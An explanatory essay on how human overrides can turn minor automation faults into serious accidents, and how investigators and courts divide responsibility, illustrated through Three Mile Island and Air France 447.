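# When human overrides make small automation and AI faults worse, and who is held responsible

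## Faults, overrides and how investigators assign cause

A lift stops between two floors because a door sensor gives a false reading, and the people inside are safe as long as they wait. One of them forces the doors, tries to climb to the landing below and falls into the shaft.

In some accidents, a machine goes slightly wrong, a person steps in, and the harm that follows is far greater than the machine would have caused alone. This happens wherever people supervise automatic equipment, including in power stations, cockpits, trading firms, cars and, more recently, offices that run software agents built on AI models. Responsibility is hard to assign because several people may have contributed. For example, a passenger may have forced a set of doors, but somebody else built doors that a passenger could force, and another person left the alarm bell unanswered. Accident investigators, regulators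 and courts divide responsibility in different ways and often reach different answers.

### The terms

A *fault* is a departure of a system from what it should do. A fault is *minor* if it would have caused little harm had people left it alone or used the prescribed remedy (in the lift, pressing the alarm button and waiting). The term refers to the fault's consequences, not to how bad the engineering defect is. An *override* is a human act that replaces, stops or redirects what the automated system is doing. *Escalation* is the harm after the override beyond what the fault alone would have caused (in the lift, a half-hour wait).

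Much depends on whether the system has a *safe state*, a condition in which it can wait without the harm getting worse. A stopped lift and a car stopped out of traffic are both in a safe state. An aircraft at cruising altitude cannot quickly reach one, so its crew must keep flying while they work out what is wrong.

Three parties recur in these cases. The *operator* is the person at the controls, on site or remote. (Aviation authorities also use the word in a different sense, to mean an airline.) The *deployer* is the organisation that runs the system, trains its operators and sets their procedures. The *designer* is the organisation that built it, including its displays, alarms and override controls. *Attribution* means dividing an incident's causes or blame among the equipment and these three parties.

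Overrides come in four kinds, which fail in different ways: taking control, switching something off, reverting to an earlier version and changing settings. Taking control means doing the machine's work, as when a pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies or a driver seizes the wheel, and it requires practised skill immediately. Switching something off takes no manual skill, but the person has to know what else the part was doing. A pump or protective computer that looks like the source of the trouble may be keeping the rest of the system working. An engineer who undoes last night's software update is reverting the system. Reverting or changing settings can create a mismatch, because the old version may have to work with data or other machines that have changed since.

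Answering a machine's question hardly looks like an override. When a self-driving car cannot classify what is in front of it, it sends a query to a remote employee and acts on the answer. Engineers call this *remote assistance* because the car keeps driving itself. In *remote driving*, a distant person takes control of the steering and speed. An employee giving remote assistance knows only what the query and the camera images show about the scene.

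### Why late intervention is hard

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which deals mainly with process plants and takes some examples from flight decks. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves them the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails. These tasks form an arbitrary collection, and the designer gives little thought to how a person will manage them.

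Lack of practice is the most obvious obstacle. In studies Bainbridge cited, experienced process operators brought a plant smoothly to a new output level with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshot the target and swung back and forth around it. Physical skill decays without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic process may have become a novice. If he takes over, he may set the process swinging. He then has to wait to see the effect of each action, and he cannot easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or his own last mistake. Correcting his corrections adds to his workload. Because this happens when something is already wrong and the plant needs unusual handling, Bainbridge argued that the person taking over should be more skilled than average and less busy.

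The person also lacks a picture of what is going on. Operators who control a plant by hand keep a running set of predictions and decisions about it in their heads, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get the feel of the process. An operator summoned by an alarm does not have that time, and if they must act quickly, they act on very little information. The automation can make this worse by hiding the fault. A controller that compensates for a developing failure keeps the readings steady until it no longer can, so the operator takes over the plant in its worst condition.

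People also cannot make up for this by watching closely. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments which found that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. Alarms therefore have to do the monitoring, and somebody must then notice when the alarms fail. Asking operators to keep a log does not solve the problem either, since they can write down numbers without paying attention to them. As automation improves, people have to step in less often, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training.

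Bainbridge's paper also cites a 1972 observation by H. W. Sinaiko about people who shared a task with a computer. They let the computer do most of the work when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. Bainbridge also reports a simulator result in which manual control did better on a single simple task, but the autopilot did better in a busy cockpit setting. If both findings hold generally, people are most inclined to override the machine when its help is most useful. However, these were separate studies of different tasks, so together they only give reason to suspect this pattern.

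Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is a simple and cheap way to make a process safe. If a failure develops over minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening before acting. For failures that take seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

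The paper builds its argument from other people's research, and it explains why overrides go wrong without estimating how often they do. It also does not imply that people should never override automation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) concentrates on the opposite mistake, *automation bias*, which is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, for example by doing nothing because no alarm has sounded or by following a wrong instruction. Yet one of its cases, the US Navy's AEGIS weapons system, involves harm from a bias *against* the automation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues more generally that engineers treat the variability of human behaviour as a liability to suppress, although the usual engineering solutions would not work without it. Accident files rarely show that benefit, because a successful override seldom leaves an accident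 to investigate.

### What an investigation is for

Aviation has unusually explicit rules about the purpose of an investigation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, sets them in an annex to the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international civil aviation. ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024) states that the sole objective of a safety investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. British law repeats the rule in nearly the same words, under the heading *Purpose of the investigation of accidents and incidents*. SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022) also lists a provision in the annex on keeping certain records from disclosure. This supports the purpose of the investigation, since pilots and engineers will say less if they expect their words to be used to prosecute them.

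These investigations also involve the designer's side. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* lists the state with jurisdiction over the company that did the aircraft's final assembly as one of the states concerned. A country that lost many citizens may also send an expert, who can visit the scene and receive the final report.

Investigators who do not apportion blame must still record why an accident happened, and they do so in two main ways. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) issues a *probable cause*, a short official statement of what caused the accident, and can add *contributing factors*, conditions that made the accident more likely or worse. Other bodies list the factors without ranking them. For the lift accident, the probable cause in an NTSB-style report might be the passenger's decision to force the doors, with the unanswered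 alarm and the weak door lock as contributing factors. An unranked list would include the same three items without singling one out. The facts would be the same, but a newspaper would more readily take its headline from the NTSB-style version.

Some specialists distrust the ranking of causes altogether. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000) write in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that even identifying a "primary" cause is "fraught with problems". Official bodies can also disagree about the same accident. Brazil and the NTSB reached different conclusions about the collision between Gol flight 1907 and an Embraer jet, according to a list of accidents for students to analyse from MIT OpenCourseWare (2016).

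Both formats rely on the *counterfactual test*, under which a factor is a cause if the harm would not have occurred had that factor been different and everything else the same. Nobody would have fallen if the passenger had waited, if the sensor had worked, or if the doors had stayed locked between floors. All three factors therefore count as causes, and the test provides no way to rank them. It can also clear everybody. If two technicians each make a mistake that would have wrecked a machine on its own, the machine would still have been wrecked without either one of the mistakes, so neither counts as a cause.

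To judge what would have happened without an override, investigators must work out what the machine would have done if left alone, and they often have to rely on simulation or guesswork. Both the size of the escalation and the claim that the fault was minor depend on the answer.

A civil court decides whether one party must compensate another, usually by asking whether the defendant breached a legal duty or sold a defective product, and thereby caused the loss. A criminal court decides whether a particular person or company committed an offence, using a higher standard of proof and often considering the defendant's state of mind. A safety investigator can write that an airline's training did not cover a certain failure without implying that the airline breached any duty, because the finding is meant to get the training changed. ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation*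 (2015) therefore requires any proceedings over blame or liability to be kept separate from the safety investigation. Civil courts can also do things that safety reports do not, such as assign numerical shares of responsibility or apply the doctrine of *intervening cause*, under which a later act may relieve an earlier wrongdoer of liability, usually only if that act was not foreseeable.

### Three methods

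The best-known model of how accidents happen is the British psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. An organisation puts several layers of defence between a hazard and a disaster. Every layer has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Reason distinguished *active failures*, the unsafe acts of people at the controls, from *latent failures*, which may lie unnoticed for weeks or longer in the state of the crew, the supervision or the decisions of senior management. An investigator who follows the model must keep looking after finding the last person who touched the controls. Shappell and Wiegmann admired the model but complained that it is only a theory and doesn't define the holes, so investigators don't know what to look for.

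To address this, they developed HFACS, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents, then refined it with data from the Army, the Air Force, the NTSB and the FAA. It turns Reason's layers into four levels, each divided into categories that an analyst can tick.

| Level | Categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Skill-based, decision and perceptual errors; routine and exceptional violations | Omitted checklist item; misdiagnosed emergency; unauthorised approach |
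| Preconditions | Adverse mental or physiological states; physical or mental limits; poor crew coordination; personal unreadiness | Fixation on one task; fatigue; breach of rest rules |
| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision; badly planned operations; uncorrected known problems; supervisory violations | Missing training; a dictatorial captain paired with a weak co-pilot |
| Organisational influences | Resource management; climate; operational process | Cuts to training; unofficial rules that displace official ones; time pressure |

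One example used to illustrate the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) is a 1972 airliner crash in the Florida Everglades. The crew became absorbed in a burnt-out indicator light. The altitude hold was accidentally disconnected, and the aircraft descended slowly into the swamp without anyone watching the altitude. HFACS classifies the crew's neglect of the altitude as an unsafe act and their failure to divide the work as a precondition. The analyst must then ask who trained the crew and how.

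Moral judgement of an act depends mostly on whether it was an error or a violation. An error is an act that fails to achieve what the person intended, while a violation is wilful disregard of a rule and may be routine or exceptional. Habitually driving at 64 mph in a 55 mph zone where the police tolerate it is a routine violation. Shappell and Wiegmann insist that investigators who find a routine violation must look higher up for the people who are not enforcing the rule. Driving at 105 mph in the same zone is an exceptional violation, because it is neither typical of the driver nor condoned by the authorities.

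Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), devised CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), which treats an accident as a failure of control. The analyst draws the whole control structure, from the machine up through the operator, deployer and designer to the regulator, and marks what instructions go down and what information comes back up. The analyst then asks what each party was responsible for, what it did, and why that made sense to it at the time. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes on the method, pointing out people's mistakes "explains nothing", and nor does listing what they should have done. The notes direct attention to conflicting goals, unwritten norms, competing demands on attention, and the gap between the information that was available and what a person could actually observe.

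Leveson supports her objection to blaming "worker error" with an example from American railways, which MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Reasons for Accidents* retells. In the late nineteenth century, coupling trains by hand killed about 16,000 workers and disabled 170,000 in seven years. Managers blamed the workers' mistakes, and the accidents were treated as a matter of individual carelessness until the law prohibited coupling by hand.

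### One event, two analyses

Suppose a company keeps vaccines in a cold store that must stay between 2 and 8 °C. An automatic controller reads two sensors. One night, with the store at 5 °C, the second sensor drifts and reads 13 °C. The controller rejects that sensor, relies on the other and holds the store at 5 °C. But the main screen shows the average of the two readings, so it displays 9 °C in red and sounds an alarm. Only a second page shows that the controller has rejected the bad sensor. The technician, alone at four in the morning, switches the controller to manual, which disables the low-temperature cut-off, and runs the compressor at full power. By six o'clock the store is at −3 °C and the vaccines are ruined.

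A rule requires technicians to call the on-call engineer before using manual mode. Night staff rarely do, because the engineer often takes forty minutes to call back, and their supervisor knows it. A month earlier, a colleague received a written warning for letting a batch get warm. The company recently cut the night shift from two people to one.

An HFACS analyst begins with the technician, who misdiagnosed an emergency (a decision error) and skipped the telephone call (a routine violation). The analyst lists fatigue as a precondition, notes that the supervisor failed to correct a known problem, and puts the staffing cut under resource management. This is much better than "technician error", and it leads readily to recommendations to enforce the telephone rule, retrain the night staff and restore the second post. The misleading screen is harder to place. The 2000 version of HFACS covers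 equipment mainly as something an organisation buys or maintains, so the analyst can record that the company bought a poorly designed controller. None of the four levels directs the analyst to ask the manufacturer why the screen showed an average.

In CAST, the analyst asks why manual mode made sense to the technician. He saw 9 °C in red and had no reason to open the other page, where he would have found the fact that would have calmed him. He also knew what had happened to the colleague whose batch got warm, and forty minutes was a long time to watch a red number. The analyst then asks the manufacturer the same question. Its engineers perhaps assumed that anyone who saw an alarm would open the second page, and customers never told them that nobody did. The recommendations therefore change to showing the reading on which the controller is acting, keeping the low-temperature cut-off working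 in manual mode, and giving customers a way to report confusing alarms.

The two analysts have the same facts and do not contradict each other. HFACS directs attention mainly to the operator and deployer, though a careful analyst might well notice the screen too. CAST puts equal emphasis on the designer from the start, but a careful analyst would still consider the staffing. Because HFACS has fixed categories, a safety office can code hundreds of accidents and count which failures recur. CAST reports are harder to count and depend more on the analyst's judgement, including about when "it made sense at the time" is being used to excuse an act rather than explain it.

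### Hindsight and the moral crumple zone

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to think it was more foreseeable than it was. Dekker writes in *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents* that an investigator almost certainly knows more about the accident than the people caught up in it. Suppose that in the cold store case the second sensor had been right, the store had really been at 13 °C, and the controller had trusted the wrong sensor. The screen would have looked exactly the same, and the technician would have done the same thing and saved the stock. Anyone who would thank him in that case but dismiss him in the actual one is judging the outcome, at least to the extent that his decision rested on the screen.

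In *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations*, the safety writer Sidney Dekker (2017) contrasts an old view, that human error causes accidents, with a new view, that human error is a symptom of deeper trouble in the system. On the new view, investigators have to find out how people's assessments and actions made sense in their circumstances. Organisations have motives to keep the old view. Reason (1997) observed that "write another procedure" and "blame and train" may do little to prevent the next accident, but they relieve anxiety because the organisation can be seen to act.

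In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish argues that a person in an automated system can instead protect the technology, by absorbing the moral and legal responsibility when it fails.

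Elish argues that pilots are still held responsible for flights even though they now share control. Designers, managers and software now determine much of what an aircraft does, yet a US regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for its operation and the final authority over it, and courts have consistently upheld this. Certification reinforces the effect, because an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, although research shows that people handle such sudden handovers badly. If the handover fails, as Elish argues it did on Air France 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the pilot is blamed by elimination.

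Elish's most recent case is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Within days the local police chief told a reporter that Uber would likely not be at fault, and he did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Two months later a preliminary NTSB report described how the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and the Volvo's own safety features were disabled while Uber's system was driving.

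Elish does not claim that this always happens. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the blame went to its software and its maker. She points to two differences. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time inquiries had assigned fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians' only sign of a malfunction was that patients reported pain. She expects crumple zones chiefly after sudden, highly publicised accidents in which the operator could see that something was wrong. Her evidence is a close reading of a few well-known cases and their press coverage, mostly American. This shows that the pattern exists, but not how common it is. Kahn and colleagues, however, remark that the software often gets the blame when autonomous vehicles have accidents.

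Some operators really are negligent. Elish grants that the operators at Three Mile Island, the nuclear plant that suffered a partial meltdown in 1979, made the accident worse. But her definition is about misattributed responsibility, and showing that blame is misplaced requires knowing how much control the operator had. Sympathy for the person nearest the accident does not establish that. HFACS has a category for pilots who knew the rule, could have followed it and chose not to, and Shappell and Wiegmann say that looking higher in the organisation does not lessen the aircrew's part.

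The case against the cold-store technician is moderate. He broke a rule that he knew, but his colleagues broke it too and their supervisor let them. A phone call might have saved the stock only if the engineer had called back in time. The case against him would be much stronger if he had been the only person on the night shift who never called, or if he had opened the second page and ignored it, but the manufacturer would still have to explain the screen.

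## Three Mile Island, 1979: operators cut back the emergency cooling

The most serious accident at an American commercial nuclear power plant happened at Three Mile Island, near Middletown, Pennsylvania. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps in the non-nuclear part of Unit 2 stopped sending water to the steam generators. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, and its emergency cooling started automatically two minutes later. But the operators did not know that a valve had stuck open. They cut the emergency cooling back to a fraction of its flow, and part of the reactor core melted.

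The accident damaged the plant far more than it harmed people. The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, puts the average dose to the two million people in the area at about 1 millirem, compared with 6 for a chest X-ray. In December 1981, NZPA-Reuter's *N-firm sues U.S. Govt* gave an estimate of up to $1.3 billion for the clean-up cost, and workers did not finish removing the fuel until January 1990.

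### The plant and the sequence

In a reactor of this type, water flows through the core, picks up heat and carries it to the steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water, the feedwater, to drive a turbine. The water in the reactor loop is at 500 to 600 °F but must not boil, so high pressure keeps it liquid far above its usual boiling point. In *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, 1979), John Kemeny, the mathematician who chaired the presidential inquiry into the accident, compared the arrangement to a pressure cooker. A tank called the pressurizer, part water and part steam, keeps the pressure steady. If the pressure climbs too high, a relief valve at the top of the tank opens and lets steam out. If the relief valve leaks or sticks, operators can close a second valve on the same pipe, the block valve.

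Kemeny's commission published its report in October 1979. It gives these times, counted from the moment the feedwater pumps stopped.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pressure rises and the relief valve opens |
| 8 seconds | The reactor shuts down automatically |
| 13 seconds | Pressure has fallen far enough for the relief valve to close, but it sticks open |
| 2 minutes | Emergency injection starts automatically, at about 1,000 gallons a minute |
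| About 4½ minutes | Operators stop one injection pump and cut the other to under 100 gallons a minute |
| 8 minutes | An operator finds closed valves on the backup feedwater line and opens them |
| 73 to 100 minutes | Operators switch off the main coolant pumps, which are vibrating |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | Operators close the block valve and stop the leak |

The closed feedwater valves were a separate mistake, made before the accident. They distracted the crew, but the commission judged that they made no significant difference to the outcome. Switching off the coolant pumps mattered much more. While the pumps ran, they pushed a mixture of water and steam through the core, which cooled it somewhat. Once they stopped, the water level in the reactor vessel fell and the fuel overheated.

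### Why cutting the flow looked right

The reactor vessel had no gauge to show whether water covered the core. The vessel was always full in normal operation, so its designers saw no need for one. The operators judged the amount of water in the whole system from the level in the pressurizer, and that level was high and rising.

For most leaks this would have been a sound guide. If a pipe full of water breaks, the pressure and the pressurizer level fall together. But if steam leaks from the top of the pressurizer, the pressure drops until the hot water elsewhere in the loop starts to boil, and the steam bubbles take up room and push water into the pressurizer. The level then rises even though the system is losing water. The gauge was working, but the operators could no longer use it to judge how much water was in the system.

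The operators had been trained to treat a high pressurizer level as dangerous. When a pressurizer is completely full, it has no steam left to act as a cushion, so a small change in temperature can cause a large swing in pressure, which can damage the plant. Mike Derivan was a shift supervisor at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. His paper *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* says the company stressed the rule against filling the pressurizer so heavily that candidates who broke it failed the company's certification exam. The Three Mile Island crew saw the level climbing while the emergency pumps ran, so they followed the rule and cut back the emergency cooling.

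The operators might still have worked out that they had a leak if they had known that the relief valve was stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve was receiving the electrical signal that held it open. When the signal stopped, the light went out, and the operators thought the valve had closed. This kind of display is accurate only when the equipment responds to the signal, so it can't help operators detect a stuck valve.

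The crew had other clues that the relief valve was open. The pipe beyond it was hot, as it would be with steam passing through it. But the valve, or one near it, had leaked slightly for weeks, and the crew had grown used to high readings there. The plant's procedures called for closing the block valve when that pipe ran hot, but the utility had kept the plant running without doing so. Shappell and Wiegmann trace this kind of tolerated rule-breaking to supervisors, and here it deprived the crew of a second way to spot the open valve. The pressure gauge also read low while the pressurizer level read high, a combination nobody had trained the operators for. More than a hundred alarms were sounding or flashing at the time.

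### What the automatic cooling would have done

The Kemeny Commission concluded that Three Mile Island would have been a relatively insignificant incident if the operators, or those supervising them, had kept the emergency cooling on through the early stages. Derivan, who defends the operators and disputes much else in the official account, agrees.

A rough calculation also indicates that the core would very probably have stayed under water if the operators had not cut back the emergency pumps. The commission estimated that the system lost about 32,000 gallons through the stuck valve and a drain line in the first 100 minutes. That averages 320 gallons a minute, about a third of what the pumps delivered before the cutback. The comparison is not exact, because with full injection the pressurizer would have filled and the valve would have passed water instead of steam. Full injection would still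 have left a mess to clean up and perhaps some damaged equipment.

The stuck valve was therefore a minor fault in the sense used here, and nearly all the damage came from its escalation. Operators could have contained the fault by leaving the emergency cooling alone or by closing the block valve, which was the prescribed remedy.

### What the inquiries found

The Kemeny Commission wrote that inappropriate operator action was the major factor that turned the incident into a serious accident. But it explained that action by poor training, unclear procedures, a badly designed control room and a failure to learn from earlier incidents, which it attributed to the utility, its suppliers and the NRC. The commission thought that so many deficiencies made an accident of this kind bound to happen eventually, whether or not operator error explained this one. It also judged the NRC, as then organised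 and staffed, unable to ensure an acceptable level of safety.

The NRC commissioned its own inquiry from an outside lawyer, Mitchell Rogovin, who reported with George Frampton in 1980. Their report attributed the main weaknesses in reactor safety more to management than to hardware. It criticised how the industry and the NRC handled experience from operating plants and, like the Kemeny report, discussed the shortcomings of Babcock & Wilcox's simulator training.

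The NRC now attributes the accident to "a combination of personnel error, design deficiencies, and component failures", without ranking them. It does not name itself among these causes, although the reforms it then lists include many changes to its own inspections and enforcement.

Derivan complains that the public remembers only "operator error", and that the inquiries encouraged this. In his reading, the Kemeny report treated operator error as the fundamental cause and everything else as contributing factors. It never said plainly that the manufacturer did not understand how its reactor would respond to a leak at the top of the pressurizer. He suspects that the investigators knew this and kept quiet, partly because a lawsuit was coming and partly because they did not want people asking what else the industry had got wrong. He offers no evidence of their motives and admits he is speculating.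 The charge that the investigators sacrificed the operators is also hard to reconcile with a report so critical of the manufacturer and the regulator. His criticism of the missing physics is stronger. A reader who learns only that the training was deficient may think the operators had too little of it, when on this point they had thoroughly learned the wrong lesson.

### The same mistake at Davis-Besse

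Eighteen months before the accident, another crew had been in nearly the same position. If the failings of the people on shift that night caused the accident, the earlier crew should have done better.

On 24 September 1977 a false signal at Davis-Besse interrupted the feedwater. The relief valve received nine open and close signals in 40 seconds, according to an NRC record, and then stuck open. A later NRC analysis traced the failure to a relay missing from the valve's control circuit. An operator shut down the reactor by hand, and 70 seconds later falling pressure triggered the emergency injection of cooling water. The crew then saw the pressurizer level rising and turned the injection off.

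Derivan was in charge of that shift. He writes that five licensed operators took part in the decision or went along with it, and that none objected. After about twenty minutes he realised what was happening, and the crew closed the block valve. Even then they were reluctant to restart the injection, because the pressurizer still read high. The reactor suffered no damage.

Two crews at different plants, about a dozen people by Derivan's count, read the same signs the same way. That makes the case against the Three Mile Island operators for cutting the flow much weaker. The most likely explanation is that both crews had the manufacturer's training and faced a type of leak it did not cover.

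The operators at Three Mile Island took more than two hours to find the open valve, much longer than the twenty minutes or so that Derivan's crew needed. Their core did not seriously overheat until after the last coolant pumps stopped, 100 minutes in, so a diagnosis as quick as Derivan's, followed by full injection, would probably have saved it. But one quick diagnosis is a poor basis for judging what a competent crew should manage. Derivan's crew also had a reactor that was much easier to keep cool. A reactor goes on producing heat after it shuts down, and the amount depends on its power level and how long it has been running. Davis-Besse had been at only 9.5 per cent of full power, by the NRC's figures, with almost new fuel, while Three Mile Island had been running close to full power.

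Bert Dunn was an engineer who managed Babcock & Wilcox's analysis of emergency cooling. In February 1978, thirteen months before Three Mile Island, he wrote a memo about the Ohio incident to the company's licensing manager. In *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*, Dunn (1978) warned that the same event in a reactor at full power, with well-used fuel, would possibly or even probably have uncovered the core and might have damaged the fuel. He also wrote that the company had not given operators enough information about recovering from a leak.

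Dunn also proposed a rule that operators should stop the high-pressure injection in only two situations. In the first, a separate low-pressure system had steadily supplied more water than the high-pressure pumps could for ten minutes. In the second, the reactor's cooling water was back at normal pressure and no hotter than normal, which would show that it was not boiling. Operators could check both conditions with existing instruments, and neither relied on the pressurizer level alone. At Three Mile Island the pressure was far too low to meet the second condition, so a crew following Dunn's rule would have left the pumps running.

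Ten other people received copies of the memo. The Kemeny Commission found that no such instruction had reached the operators at Three Mile Island by the time of the accident. Derivan describes an earlier exchange that may help explain why. In November 1977, Dunn's colleague Kelly raised the same problem in a memo that asked for "thoughts" and made only a mild recommendation. Another engineer, Walters, answered that the Davis-Besse operators had responded correctly, given their training. He and the training department assumed that pressure and pressurizer level would move in the same direction during a leak.

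These memos are stronger evidence than Derivan's argument. He had turned off the same pumps, so he has a personal interest in the question, and he was writing more than thirty years later. The engineers wrote before the accident, so hindsight cannot have shaped their views. Walters's reply supports the operators' claim that they acted as they had learned to. Dunn's memo shows that at least one person at the company understood the danger and had worked out a remedy.

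### The lawsuits

General Public Utilities, which owned the plant, sued Babcock & Wilcox in New York. Owen (1982), in *General Public Utilities Corp. v. Babcock & Wilcox*, describes the case as arising from "calamitous events". A manufacturer in this position can try to argue that the operators' conduct was an intervening cause, but that is difficult when its own engineer has described the conduct in advance and asked for a rule against it. The utility's case also had weaknesses, because the utility employed the operators and had kept the plant running with a leaking valve.

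The two sides settled in January 1983, partway through the trial, so no judge or jury decided between them. The utility had claimed $4 billion. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Mile Island suit resolved out of court* (1983), it accepted rebates of up to $37 million on equipment and services it bought from Babcock & Wilcox over the next ten years. That is less than 1 per cent of the claim, and the utility had to remain a customer to collect it. The small settlement is little evidence of who was at fault, because companies settle to avoid a long trial's cost or protect a business relationship as well as because their case is weak. NRC staff then reviewed the trial record to see whether it changed the agency's understanding of the accident, and the agency published their review as *Report of the Review of the Babcock and Wilcox* (1983).

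The utility had also sued the government for $4 billion, blaming the NRC for the accident. In *General Public Utilities Corp. v. United States* (Troutman, 1982), the judge begins the background with the same loss of feedwater and notes that Babcock & Wilcox designed the plant. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1984 because the law protects agencies from damages over decisions left to their discretion. That ruling did not settle whether the NRC had contributed to the accident, and Derivan still considers the manufacturer's liability unresolved.

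## Air France 447, 2009: a brief loss of airspeed and two opposite verdicts

The companies behind Three Mile Island settled before a court could weigh their mistakes against those of the operators. French criminal courts have twice weighed the mistakes of Air France 447's crew against those of the airline and the manufacturer, and reached opposite verdicts.

On 1 June 2009 the flight, an Airbus A330 carrying 228 people, was crossing the Atlantic at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Ice crystals probably blocked its speed sensors briefly, and the autopilot switched off. The co-pilot who took over raised the nose, the aircraft lost lift, and it hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing everyone on board.

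### Speed sensors, stalls and control laws

An airliner's computers calculate its speed from two air pressures. A *pitot tube*, an open tube that points forwards, measures the pressure of the oncoming air, which rises with speed. Other sensors measure the ordinary pressure of the outside air. The A330 has three pitot tubes feeding three separate systems, so if one fails, the other two should still agree.

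Ice crystals can block several pitot tubes at once, according to the *Final Report* (2012) of BEA, the French air accident investigation authority. The crystals bounce off the outside of a tube but enter its mouth. If they arrive faster than the heater and drains can remove them, they pile up inside, the measured pressure drops, and the airspeed reading falls. In BEA's example, an A330 flying at 272 knots would show an airspeed of 97. The blockage usually clears by itself within a minute or two.

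A *stall* is a loss of lift that happens when the angle at which the wing meets the air, called the *angle of attack*, is too steep. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. A slower aircraft needs a larger angle to stay level, so losing speed brings a stall closer. The margin is small at cruising height, where BEA puts the difference between normal cruise and the point where the stall warning sounds at about 1.5 degrees, or 40 knots.

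An A330 pilot normally cannot stall the aircraft. Computers translate side-stick movements into movements of the control surfaces, following sets of rules called *control laws*. Under *normal law*, they keep the angle of attack below the stalling point even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. But when the measured speeds differ too much, or drop by more than 30 knots in a second, the computers change to *alternate law*, which removes the stall protection and leaves only an audible warning. In the version that follows a loss of airspeed data, the stick also controls the ailerons directly, so the aircraft rolls differently than the pilot is used to.

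### From icing to impact

BEA's timeline, counted here from the moment the autopilot disconnected, runs as follows.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Autopilot and then automatic thrust disconnect. The co-pilot in the right seat takes control and raises the nose. The stall warning sounds twice, briefly |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display is correct again, at 223 knots |
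| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts again and continues. The flying co-pilot selects take-off thrust and pulls the nose up |
| About 1 minute | The right-hand and standby speeds are correct again, at 185 knots. The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet |
| 1 minute 32 seconds | The other co-pilot takes control, and the first takes it back almost at once |
| About 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns from his rest. The warning stops after 54 seconds, with the aircraft falling through 35,000 feet |
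| About 2 minutes 12 seconds | The flying co-pilot pushes the nose down, and the stall warning returns |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | Impact, at a descent rate of nearly 11,000 feet a minute |

The left-hand speed display was wrong for 29 seconds. The co-pilot flying the aircraft was looking at the right-hand display, whose speed the flight recorder did not store. BEA concluded that this speed became valid again at the same time as the standby instrument's, about a minute after the autopilot disconnected. All the speeds failed again later, when the aircraft was already deep in the stall.

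By the time the continuous stall warning began, one of the two main displays had been showing the correct airspeed for about fifteen seconds. The other co-pilot had noticed the climb and asked the flying co-pilot several times to descend. He lowered the nose somewhat and briefly had the roll under control, but when the warning sounded, he pulled up again.

Unlike the emergency cooling at Three Mile Island, the autopilot had stopped working, so a pilot had to take over. The aircraft began to roll to the right as soon as the autopilot disconnected, and he had to correct that, but he did not need to change the climb angle or the thrust. An aircraft in steady cruise will stay close to its old speed if the pilot holds roughly the same nose angle and engine power, whatever the speed display shows. The icing was therefore a minor fault if the crew could do that for about a minute, and nearly all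 the harm came from the climb and the failure to end the stall.

### A warning that stopped when the danger grew

The sensors that measure the angle of attack need enough airflow to give a true reading. Airbus therefore had the computers discard the sensors' readings whenever all three measured speeds were below 60 knots, which prevented false alarms. The stall warning could not sound without a valid angle.

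On Air France 447 the angle of attack passed 40 degrees as the aircraft fell. The pitot tubes then pointed far away from the oncoming air, the measured speeds dropped sharply, and the stall warning went silent although the aircraft was still fully stalled. When the co-pilot finally pushed the nose down, the angle shrank, the speeds became valid and the warning came back. The crew could easily have taken this as a sign that lowering the nose, the correct action, was making things worse. An angle-of-attack display might have corrected that impression, but the cockpit had none.

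This design may well explain why three qualified pilots did not work out what was happening after the aircraft stalled. It cannot explain the stall itself, because the warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds before it stopped.

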